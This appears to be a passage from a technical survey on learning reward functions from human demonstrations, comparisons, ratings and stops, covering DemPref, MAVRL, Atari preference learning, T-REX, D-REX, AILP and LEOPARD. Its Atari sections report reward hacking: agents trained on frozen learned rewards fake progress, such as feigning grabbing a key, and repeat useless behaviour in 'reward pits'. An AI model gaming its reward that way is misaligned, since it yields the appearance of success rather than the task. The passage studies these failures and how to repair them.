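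Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated people per task and 500,000 random questions to choose from. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Offering an "about equal" option helped both methods, but information gain still did better.

They also tested both methods on people. Fifteen did two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 worked with the Fetch arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in driving and tossing they also preferred the resulting behaviour. Before answering, participants ranked the features by importance, which encouraged them to answer consistently and so probably helped both methods.

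A question can be easy to answer and still confuse people about what the robot knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) argues that questions chosen only to speed up the robot's learning often mislead people, and looks for ones that also reveal what the robot has learned. One of Palan and colleagues' participants found it hard to work out what the questions were about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this problem in a user study. Participants first see three good trajectories that leave the importance of one feature unclear. They then answer 10 questions, some after getting an explanation that names the feature. The study tests whether the explanation helps the robot recover the reward.

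### Why demonstrations come first, and when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order. The robot doesn't choose the demonstrations, so they are the same whenever they come, but it can choose better questions after seeing them.

The argument is straightforward for a single question, but for a series, the proof assumes that questions chosen one at a time will together be at least as informative as those the robot would have chosen without the demonstration. This may not be true, because the best next question isn't always the start of the best series. Bıyık and colleagues choose questions one at a time because the best series is too hard to compute, and they note that this method has no general guarantee for information gain.

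In their simulations, they gave the robot one demonstration and let it ask 15 questions, using 100 random reward functions in each of four tasks. Putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than the order, particularly when the robot had asked few questions. For the delivery robot, A against C is the best first question with or without the drive.

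The theorem also assumes that the robot can't ask for particular demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues drop that assumption and let the robot pick the type of feedback with the highest expected information gain at each step, so it uses demonstrations early only if it expects them to be the most informative at that point.

Questions take up people's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$ from the information gain of each one. The robot stops when

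$$\max_Q \left[I(Q) - c(Q)\right] < 0.$$

The robot only needs to look one question ahead here, because the information gain from any given question can only fall on average as evidence accumulates. If no question is worth the effort of answering now, the robot can't expect a longer series to be worth it either. If the effort of each answer is equivalent to 0.2 bits for the delivery robot's owner, the robot asks about A and C and then stops, because no new question has an expected gain above 0.17 bits.

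But somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth. In the experiments, the researchers tuned this value on 100 simulated people so that the questions ended roughly when the estimate stopped improving. On 100 new simulated people, the rule then ended the questions at close to the best time.

### Why the reward had only a few features

The robots in these experiments had to learn between three and six weights, partly because there was little data. Fifteen answers to two-way comparisons give at most 15 bits, which may be enough to determine a few weights but not the thousands of parameters in a neural network. Palan and colleagues wanted each person to be able to train the arm to their own taste in about half an hour.

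A weighted sum also reduces the computation needed to choose questions. Bıyık and colleagues computed the features of their 500,000 candidate questions once. To predict how a person with a different $\theta$ would answer, the robot only had to multiply those features by the new weights. Sampling the belief is also much easier in four dimensions than in thousands.

The method depends on someone choosing the right features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested this with 500 simulated people, each of whom gave one demonstration and answered 10 questions. When the robot knew all three relevant features, Bayesian methods such as DemPref did as well as or better than the paper's own method, which doesn't rely on a complete list of features. When one feature was missing, DemPref did worse.

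### MAVRL

A neural network doesn't need the list of features, but using sampling to maintain a belief about its reward is slow. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses variational inference instead, adjusting the parameters of a simple probability distribution until it approximates the posterior. The inference is amortised, meaning that one network learns to produce the distribution for every situation instead of each one being fitted separately.

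For each state $s$ and action $a$, the network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. These define a bell curve, and together the curves make up a distribution $q$ over reward functions $R$. Training tries to maximise

$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\left[\log p_m(D_m \mid R)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, p\right),$$

where $D_m$ is the feedback of type $m$ and $p_m$ is its likelihood. The first term is higher when rewards drawn from $q$ explain the feedback well. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior $p$, which is a standard bell curve for every reward.

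Baur and colleagues give four types of feedback a likelihood each:

- For comparisons, they use the Bradley–Terry model.
- For demonstrations, they use the turn-by-turn model, which depends on $Q^*$, the best return obtainable after each action.
- For ratings, they add random noise to a trajectory's return and assign a score according to which thresholds the result falls between.
- For stops, where a supervisor halts the agent, the chance of a stop at each step grows with the reward the agent has lost through poor actions, and recent losses count most.

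The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops need $Q^*$, which is slow to compute for every candidate reward. MAVRL avoids this by training a second network to estimate $Q^*$ alongside the reward. An extra term in the objective keeps the two consistent by pushing the reward for a step toward the estimate of $Q^*$ at that step minus the discounted estimate at the next. On small grid worlds, training took about 5 seconds, while a sampling method took about 155.

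Other methods add up a separate loss for each type of feedback, with hand-chosen weights, or train separate rewards and average them. MAVRL doesn't need such weights, because every type of feedback contributes a log-probability. But the noise settings, such as $\beta$ for comparisons and for demonstrations, still determine how much each type counts, and someone has to set or estimate them. MAVRL also has two coefficients, one for the prior penalty and one for the consistency term, that an automatic search tunes.

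The published objective also averages the log-likelihood over each dataset instead of summing it. The grid worlds had one demonstration and 64 comparisons, so unless the code rescales the terms, the demonstration gets 64 times as much weight relative to the comparisons as it would in the joint likelihood.

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL with simulated feedback on three grid worlds and three standard control problems. They trained a policy on each learned reward and scored it by the true reward, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. Scores can exceed 100 because the policy trained on the true reward is only approximately optimal. They averaged the results over 10 runs.

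| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Both | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 77.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 75.6 | 93.5 |

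All four types together did well everywhere, and much better than averaging separately trained rewards, which scored 54.9 on the cliff grid and 59.9 on Lunar Lander. But CartPole was the only environment where combining demonstrations and comparisons beat using the better of the two alone. On Lunar Lander, adding comparisons to the demonstrations lowered the score by 40 points. The combination brought the learned reward closer to the true one in two of the three grid worlds, by a measure unaffected by scale, constant shifts and potential shaping, so a reward that was more accurate on average didn't always lead to better behaviour.

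The combinations in the table also had more data than the single types. When Baur and colleagues kept the total number of pieces of feedback the same, all four types together scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3 on the three grids, while the best single type scored 61.6, 70.0 and 74.5. Some pairs still had a clear advantage, such as demonstrations with ratings, which scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse one. On the control problems, all four types together did about as well as demonstrations alone. This comparison counts a demonstration and a rating as one piece of feedback each, although a demonstration usually takes a person more effort.

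Using several types of feedback gave some protection against bad data. The full combination kept at least 90% of its score on all three grids when the comparisons were much noisier than the model assumed, but only 38%, 50% and 77% when the demonstrations were. The larger drop may be partly due to the heavy weight on a single demonstration.

MAVRL's likelihoods still assume that people make mistakes in a particular pattern and that each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the reward is known. The simulated people fitted these assumptions except in the tests with bad data, and Baur and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work. MAVRL's belief is also simpler than DemPref's sample, because it treats the uncertainty about each state and action separately. The delivery robot's belief links B and C, since a higher $w$ would make both worse, but separate bell curves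 can't represent that link. MAVRL's reward is more flexible than DemPref's, but MAVRL doesn't yet use its uncertainty to choose questions as DemPref does.

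## Demonstrations for the policy, preferences for the reward: Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) was the first large test of combining demonstrations and preferences with neural networks, a year before DemPref. The researchers trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. The team, three of whose six members had worked on the 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, wanted to fix two weaknesses of learning from preferences alone. An agent that explores at random gives people little variety to compare, and a person comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits of information per hour. A few recorded games by a good player might help with both.

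DemPref turns demonstrations into a belief about the reward. Ibarz and colleagues instead used demonstrations mainly to train the policy, and relied on preferences to learn the reward.

### The training protocol

The policy uses a function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. A separate network estimates the reward. Training goes as follows:

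1. An expert plays the game a few times.
2. The policy learns to copy the expert by behavioural cloning.
3. The policy plays the game, and the system picks random pairs of clips from the result. Each clip is 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds.
4. An annotator compares the clips in each pair.
5. The reward network learns to predict the answers, as in the experiment by Christiano and colleagues.
6. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the network.
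7. The policy plays 100,000 steps and learns from the network's rewards. The annotator then compares clips from this new play, and the network trains on all the answers so far. This step repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps.

Step 6 is necessary because the policy's learning algorithm needs a reward for every timestep of a demonstration, and in step 2 the untrained network outputs only small random numbers.

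That algorithm is DQfD, which *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced for games with a known score. It trains on samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer. In Ibarz and colleagues' version, the buffer contains no rewards. The reward network computes them each time the algorithm draws a sample, so even old experience gets rewards from the latest version of the network.

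### What the demonstrations are for

Copying the expert gives the policy a starting point. The first clips the annotator sees then look more like real play and less like random button presses, so the annotator's answers are more informative.

The demonstrations also stay in the replay buffer throughout training. Once the buffer is full, the agent's newest experience replaces its oldest, but nothing replaces the demonstrations. For every demonstrated step, the algorithm adds a penalty called the large-margin loss:

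$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, and the margin $l$ is 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The penalty is zero only when $Q$ values the expert's action at least 1 higher than every other action. Hester and colleagues added the penalty because demonstrations don't show where the other actions lead. Without it, $Q$ might give one of those actions an unjustified high value, and training would spread the error to earlier states.

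The penalty applies whatever the learned reward is. Suppose the delivery robot has learned from its owner's answers that $w=3$, so that route A is worth −4 and route B −5, but its only demonstration is a drive along B. If $Q$ matches these rewards, the penalty is $(-4+1)-(-5)=2$. A robot that minimises the squared errors in $Q$ plus this penalty, with equal weights, ends up with −4.5 for both routes, so it no longer prefers A because of the demonstration, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

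The demonstrations can also provide training data for the reward network. The system pairs each clip from step 3 with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the demonstration as preferred. With 500 initial pairs, this adds 1,000 labels without extra work for the annotator. Without this option, the demonstrations affect the reward only by changing which clips the agent produces. Several later methods also rank demonstrations above the agent's behaviour.

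### The nine games

Ibarz and colleagues used six games from earlier work and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore, meaning that an agent trying random actions rarely earns points. A black patch hid the score on the screen so neither network could read it. Ibarz and colleagues reused recordings from Hester and colleagues' study, in which an expert game tester played each game three to nine times.

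The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start and the rest at a decreasing rate during training. The other schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In most experiments, a program compared the clips by the game's real score. Each experiment had three runs. Ibarz and colleagues also compared the combination of demonstrations and preferences with imitation alone and with preferences alone.

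The next table shows average scores. Agents that learned from preferences used 6,800 labels. The imitation scores come from Hester and colleagues' experiments with the same demonstrations. In the last column, DQfD used both the demonstrations and the game's real reward.

| Game | Game tester | Imitation alone | Preferences alone | Both, with automatic labels | Demonstrations and real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
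| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 4 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
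| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

### What each source added

Demonstrations helped most in the three games that are hard to explore and in Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained with preferences alone made no progress, because an annotator can't prefer behavior that never appears in a clip. In Q\*bert, demonstrations and preferences together did better with the smallest schedule than preferences alone did with the full one. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

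Among the other games, demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro and possibly in Seaquest, and made no significant difference in the rest. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that the combination "outperforms using either in isolation", which is too strong for those games. The benefit in Q\*bert may also depend on the learning algorithm. They report that Christiano and colleagues' agent, which used a different algorithm, scored 13,000 in Q\*bert with 5,500 labels and no demonstrations. It scored 10,000 in Beamrider, more than twice the combination's score in that game.

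Adding preferences to demonstrations improved on imitation in most of the nine games, but Ibarz and colleagues give different counts. In the abstract, they say that their approach beats imitation in seven games, without naming a condition. In the discussion, they give the same number for about 1,000 comparisons, which matches the smallest schedule. In the results section, they report an improvement in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and say that in six games the improvement held in every condition. Six and seven could both be right if one game improved with the smallest schedule but not in some other condition, though they don't explain the difference.

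Private Eye is an exception because imitation works unusually well there. Hester and colleagues' agent scored no higher with the real reward than by imitation alone. Adding preferences made performance much worse unless the system also used automatic labels. One likely reason is that points are rare in this game, so most pairs of clips tie and the answers contain little information. Automatic labels always mark one clip as better. They also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

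The agents were superhuman in Pong and Enduro only in the sense that they outscored this game tester, who never won a game of Pong. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) also counts Breakout as superhuman, where the agents' average score of 85 was slightly above the tester's best of 79. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored less than a tenth of the tester's score.

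Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, the full schedule would take a person about nine hours. At normal playing speed, the demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 requested labels, even the worst game had a better relative score than the median game did with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. These times do not include the time the tester had spent learning to play well.

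### When the demonstrator plays badly

In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer warned that keeping poor demonstrations in the buffer will pull the policy away from the better behaviour that preferences could teach. Another asked why the system always keeps the demonstrations, since an expert's play may be suboptimal.

That seems to be what happened in Enduro. The tester averaged 641 points, while an agent trained on preferences alone reached 1,600. More labels raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations. The tester was also weak at Breakout and never tunnelled through the wall of bricks to hit it from behind. There the automatic labels lowered the score because they trained the reward network to prefer the tester's style of play.

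Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually removing the large-margin loss during training. The score improved in Enduro but fell in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations. So the right setting depends on how good the demonstrator is, which the system cannot estimate. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis inferred the demonstrator's reliability from the data, whereas here a person fixes the loss's weight in advance.

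### Simulated and human annotators

A third reviewer worried that the simulated annotator might just be helping the agent reconstruct the game's score, and thought that a fair comparison would give DQfD the score too. The last column of the table shows that comparison, and DQfD with the real reward did better in seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues reply that 6,800 labels cover less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the real reward covers all of it.

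Seaquest had the largest gap, 500 against 12,400. The player commands a submarine that shoots enemies and collects divers, and the agent never learned to surface. This was partly because the ends of games were hidden, so shooting for longer made up for the small penalty the annotator attached to losing. Comparisons also convey the sizes of rewards poorly. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. The network can learn the difference only from other comparisons with clips of intermediate value.

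To test labels from real people, Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only what they could see in the clips. In most games, the agents did about as well with human labels as with simulated ones. They did better with human labels in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Random mistakes account for some of this. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. When the researchers added errors at that rate to the simulated labels, performance barely changed in most games but got much worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

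The contractors also rewarded things that the game doesn't. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although deaths don't reduce the score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, hoping to encourage exploration. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent collected reward by repeating the same useless behaviour.

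Some of these labels may be right about what a person wants even where they disagree with the game's score, which the researchers used to grade every agent. Someone could reasonably prefer a character that stays alive, for example. But no contractor wanted the ball dropped; they were trying to judge whether an action would help later, which is hard to do from 1.7 seconds of play. Demonstrations guided exploration better because they show the whole route to a reward.

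### Training a new agent on the finished reward

A reward network that has captured the task should be able to train a new agent. Ibarz and colleagues took the networks from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though they had a fully trained reward from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. As training went on, the network's predicted reward rose steeply while the real score collapsed.

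*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of agents that exploited their objectives, describes what the agents did. In Hero, the agent fired shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it moved as if to grab a key but didn't take it, and in Private Eye, it acted as if it were catching a suspect without doing so. In each case, the network rewarded the behavior that normally comes just before a success.

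Comparing clips makes this kind of error likely. A label applies to all 25 steps of a clip, so it doesn't identify which moment earned the points. If clips that end with the key also include the approach to it, rewarding the approach predicts the labels nearly as well as rewarding the key. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned reward matched the real one better over 1,000 steps than over 25. An agent can exploit the mismatch over short spans by repeating the approach.

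In normal training, annotators can stop this. Once the agent does something useless often enough, clips of it reach the annotator, who prefers the alternatives, and the reward network learns to give that behavior less reward. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the network. In those three games, the learned reward worked as long as someone kept correcting it for the agent in training, but a new agent could not rely on it alone.

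McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a method whose reward can't train a new agent is really a way of learning a policy. The frozen-reward test took up only half a page of the Atari paper, so they repeated it with simulated preferences in simpler environments. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons. With the same number of comparisons, longer training produced better original agents but worse new ones. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a skilled agent supplies mostly good clips, so the reward network learns little about the poor behaviour a new agent starts with. Copying an expert first might have the same effect, though they didn't test demonstrations.

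In a small two-room environment with a single reward network, some new agents earned almost nothing, because the network gave high rewards in places the original agent had seldom visited. Averaging five networks solved the problem, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. Christiano and colleagues had used such an ensemble, but Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it slowed down training and didn't help them choose clips. McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

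Continued labelling can also target exploits directly. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random, so an exploit usually had to become common before anyone judged it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a hand-written reward, train a policy to maximise it, and ask for comparisons between that policy's behaviour and that of a safe reference policy, which need not perform very well. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the reward, and the cycle repeats. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction is trained to favour lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, since most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method matched or beat every alternative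 they tried, including learning the whole reward from preferences. A simulated annotator that followed the Bradley–Terry model provided the answers in these tests.

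## Turning demonstrations into comparisons

The demonstration term of the joint likelihood sums over every possible trajectory, while the preference term compares only two. Several methods therefore turn demonstrations into comparisons with recorded trajectories, so that fitting the reward becomes supervised learning for both kinds of data. A simple example is the automatic labeling in the Atari experiments, which ranked clips of the expert above clips of the agent.

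### Ranked demonstrations

Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues presented trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Someone ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best, and a neural network learns to assign higher total reward to the higher-ranked ones. The loss is the one Christiano and colleagues used for preferences, applied to pairs from the ranking. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward.

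None of the demonstrations has to be good. Suppose the delivery robot's owner has $w=1$ but is new to steering and makes three clumsy drives. The first takes 5 minutes and passes fragile objects for 1 metre, the second takes 3 minutes and passes them for 4 metres, and the third takes 8 minutes and avoids them. These drives earn −6, −7 and −8, and the owner ranks them in that order. The product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the three pairs is 0.11 if $w=0$, 0.47 if $w=1$ and 0.0005 if $w=3$. The robot chooses $w=1$, the most likely of the three, and takes route B, which earns −3, whereas copying the owner's best drive would have earned −6.

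Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so the reward they learn can favour the demonstrator's mistakes. T-REX learns a reward that ranks the better demonstrations above the worse ones, and this reward may also correctly rank behaviour that is better than any demonstration. It does so in the example because a minute or a metre counts the same on route B as on the clumsy drives. A neural network has to learn such regularities from the data.

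Twelve demonstrations yield only 66 pairs, too few to train a network. T-REX gets more pairs by cutting random pieces out of two demonstrations and giving each piece the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good attempt can include a bad stretch. In tests on simulated robots, the researchers made 5,000 pairs of 50-step pieces from as few as nine demonstrations. To get demonstrations of known quality, they saved an agent's policy at intervals while it learned from the true reward, recorded one run of each saved policy, and kept only the worst runs. Across the robot tasks and Atari games, agents trained on the learned reward often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. The method also worked with noisy rankings, and when demonstrations were ranked only by when a learner made them, on the assumption that later attempts are better.

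### Rankings made by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations is tedious, and it is hard when they are all about equally good. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, replaced the person's ranking with an automatic one. Their method, disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), works as follows:

1. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrations.
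2. The copy performs the task many times, with several levels of random noise in its actions.
3. The program labels every run with less noise as better than every run with more.
4. T-REX fits a reward to these labels and trains a new policy on it.

If the robot passes fragile objects more often as the noise increases, the fitted reward will penalise passing them. A feature that is equally common at every noise level gets little weight. On simulated robots and Atari games, agents trained this way, without human comparisons, could do significantly better than the demonstrator.

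Daniel Brown and colleagues also derived a condition that guarantees an improvement. Let $J$ be the true return, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\mathcal{D}$ the demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, the new policy beats the demonstrations on average whenever

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

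The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible return. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature totals of the new policy and the best policy, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the worst state adds 2 to the right side. The guarantee therefore requires a demonstrator whose return is well below the best possible and a very accurate learned reward. An agent can still beat its demonstrator when the condition isn't met.

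D-REX assumes that noise makes the behaviour worse, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that this may not hold in complex domains. The assumption can also fail in a simple domain if the demonstrator has a bad habit. Suppose an owner with $w=1$ always takes route A out of excessive caution. A noisy copy will sometimes turn onto route B by accident, and D-REX will label those better trips as worse. It therefore can't learn from the noise that the owner chose the wrong route, though it can still learn that clumsy steering is bad.

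*Imitating the Imperfect* also criticises both T-REX and D-REX for freezing the reward before training the policy. The policy may then reach situations that don't appear in the demonstrations, where the reward is a guess. Frozen rewards caused similar problems in Atari.

### Combining preferences with a discriminator

Adversarial methods avoid the sum over trajectories by training a discriminator instead. Adding preferences by requiring the discriminator's reward to be higher for the preferred trajectory works badly, as *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) explains. The discriminator's reward indicates what the current policy should do more often, so it changes whenever the policy does, whereas a person's preference between two trajectories doesn't depend on the policy.

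The delivery robot example shows the conflict if we treat each route as a single action. An owner with $w=1$ takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Suppose the robot's policy initially takes them with probabilities 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. A common form of the discriminator's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the owner's probability to the policy's.

| Route | Discriminator's reward at the start | Once the policy matches the owner | Repaired reward, both times |
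|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0 | −1.55 |
| B | 1.75 | 0 | −0.55 |
| C | −1.33 | 0 | −1.55 |

The discriminator's reward is initially 3.1 higher for B than for C, which is consistent with the owner saying that B is better. Once the policy matches the owner, B and C get the same reward, so the reward no longer explains that answer.

The repair adds back the term that causes the change. In adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), a network $\phi(s,a)$ estimates $\log \pi_k(a \mid s) - \log q(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $q$ the demonstrator's. The method scores trajectories with

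$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_k(a \mid s) - \phi(s,a).$$

If the estimate is perfect, the policy cancels out and $r$ equals $\log q(a \mid s)$. In the table, $r$ is then 1 higher for B than for C at both times, which is the difference in the owner's reward.

AILP trains $\phi$ on two losses. The first trains it to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's behaviour. The second, for preferences, is a hinge loss that penalises a pair only while the preferred trajectory has the lower score. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing the scores apart even when their order is right, which made training unstable in these experiments. The preference loss is multiplied by a hand-set weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent performed about as well as it did without preferences, and with $\alpha = 100$, about as well as it did without demonstrations.

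The formula also implies that preferences would add little to a perfect estimate, because the reward would be the log-probability of the demonstrator's action, whatever the person said about other trajectories. Preferences can help when there are too few demonstrations for a good estimate, or when the demonstrations are flawed and the two losses conflict.

The policy also doesn't train on the repaired reward, because in practice $\log \pi_k$ dominated the rest of the formula. Taranovic and colleagues instead trained it on $-\phi$ alone. That term still shifts, so AILP doesn't train its agent on one finished reward, even though it uses a stable score to learn from preferences.

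They tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a door, with a program answering the questions. With preferences and one expert demonstration, the agent learned all six, usually faster than the alternatives. Flawed demonstrations helped too. In the window-opening task, the agent succeeded in only 7% of attempts with one demonstration by a half-trained policy, 8% with one preference per 5,000 steps of practice, and 75% with both. With 20 preferences per 5,000 steps, it succeeded 98% of the time without a demonstration, and adding one didn't help.

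### LEOPARD and partial orderings

In August 2025, Jason Brown and colleagues published LEOPARD (Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations), which returns to an explicit reward. It starts from reward-rational choice, but limits the choice set to trajectories that the agent or a person has produced, rather than including all possible trajectories.

Their basic unit is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of trajectories and leaves other pairs unranked. LEOPARD translates feedback into partial orderings like this:

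- Each pairwise preference is an ordering of its own, with two members.
- Positive demonstrations, which show good behaviour, rank above everything the agent has done.
- Negative demonstrations, which show what to avoid, rank below everything the agent has done.
- If the person has ranked the demonstrations within either group, the ordering includes those ranks.

For each trajectory $\tau_i$ in an ordering $<_j$, the model then imagines a Boltzmann choice between $\tau_i$ and all the trajectories below it:

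$$P(<_j \mid \tau_i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_j R_\theta(\tau_i))}{\exp(\beta_j R_\theta(\tau_i)) + \sum_{\tau_k <_j \tau_i} \exp(\beta_j R_\theta(\tau_k))}.$$

Here $R_\theta$ is the learned reward and $\beta_j$ is the rationality coefficient for that kind of feedback. A trajectory with nothing ranked below it contributes a probability of 1. The likelihood of all the feedback is the product of these probabilities over trajectories and orderings. For a single preference, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and for a complete ranking, it is the series of choices that DemPref uses.

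Keeping each preference separate lets a person contradict themselves without making the ordering impossible. Negative demonstrations extend reward-rational choice, which describes feedback as picking the best option and so has no natural way to mark an option as bad.

The agent behaves randomly at first. In each round of training, a person compares pieces of its behaviour, the reward network trains on all the feedback so far, and the agent trains on the new reward. Its new trajectories then join the pool for the next round. The reward network's loss also penalises large jumps in reward between consecutive steps, which makes the reward easier for an agent to learn from.

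As the pool grows, it provides the options needed for inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the owner demonstrates route B and the robot has so far tried only C. The demonstration's probability is 0.27 if $w=0$, 0.73 if $w=1$ and 0.99 if $w=3$. The best fit is $w=3$, so the robot tries A. Adding A to the pool changes the probabilities to 0.26, 0.58 and 0.27, the same as under the maximum-entropy model. The best fit is now $w=1$, so the robot takes B. Instead of listing the routes in advance, the robot had to try A and C.

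### What a loss below log 2 guarantees

Taking the negative logarithm of the likelihood gives the loss

$$\sum_{i,j} \log\left(1 + \sum_{\tau_k <_j \tau_i} \exp\left(\beta_j\left(R_\theta(\tau_k) - R_\theta(\tau_i)\right)\right)\right).$$

No term in the loss can be negative. If the reward scores the lower-ranked trajectory in a pair at least as high as the higher-ranked one, the exponential for that pair is at least 1, so its term is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A total loss below $\log 2$ therefore means that the reward reproduces every ordering the person stated. More generally, if the total loss is at most $\epsilon$, the higher-ranked trajectory's score minus the lower-ranked one's is more than $-\frac{1}{\beta_j}\log(e^{\epsilon}-1)$ for every pair.

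Jason Brown and colleagues show that some simpler formulas lack this property. One requires only that the person's choice from the whole pool be one of the positive demonstrations. A reward function can satisfy this by scoring one demonstration very high and another below the agent's worst behaviour. If the agent can learn the high-scoring behaviour only by first behaving like the low-scoring demonstration, it gets stuck. This formula also raises each demonstration's reward in proportion to how highly the network already scores it, so random initial differences between demonstrations grow.

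The guarantee is hard to use with real data, however, because the limit applies to the total loss. With 256 preferences, the average loss per answer must be below 0.0027, so the model has to give the answers a typical probability of at least 99.7%. A total loss above $\log 2$ doesn't mean that the reward gets any pair wrong. If the owner once prefers A to B and once B to A, those two answers alone add at least $2\log 2$ to the loss, which puts it over the limit. A reward that reproduces every answer also reproduces any mistakes people made.

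### Tests against two alternatives

The LEOPARD experiments took place in four simulated environments: Half Cheetah and Ant, in which robots run forward; Lunar Lander; and Cliff Walking, a grid world with a cliff to avoid. Programs supplied all the feedback, answering comparisons at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Positive demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and negative ones came from agents trained on the same reward with its sign reversed. Every experiment used 16 random seeds.

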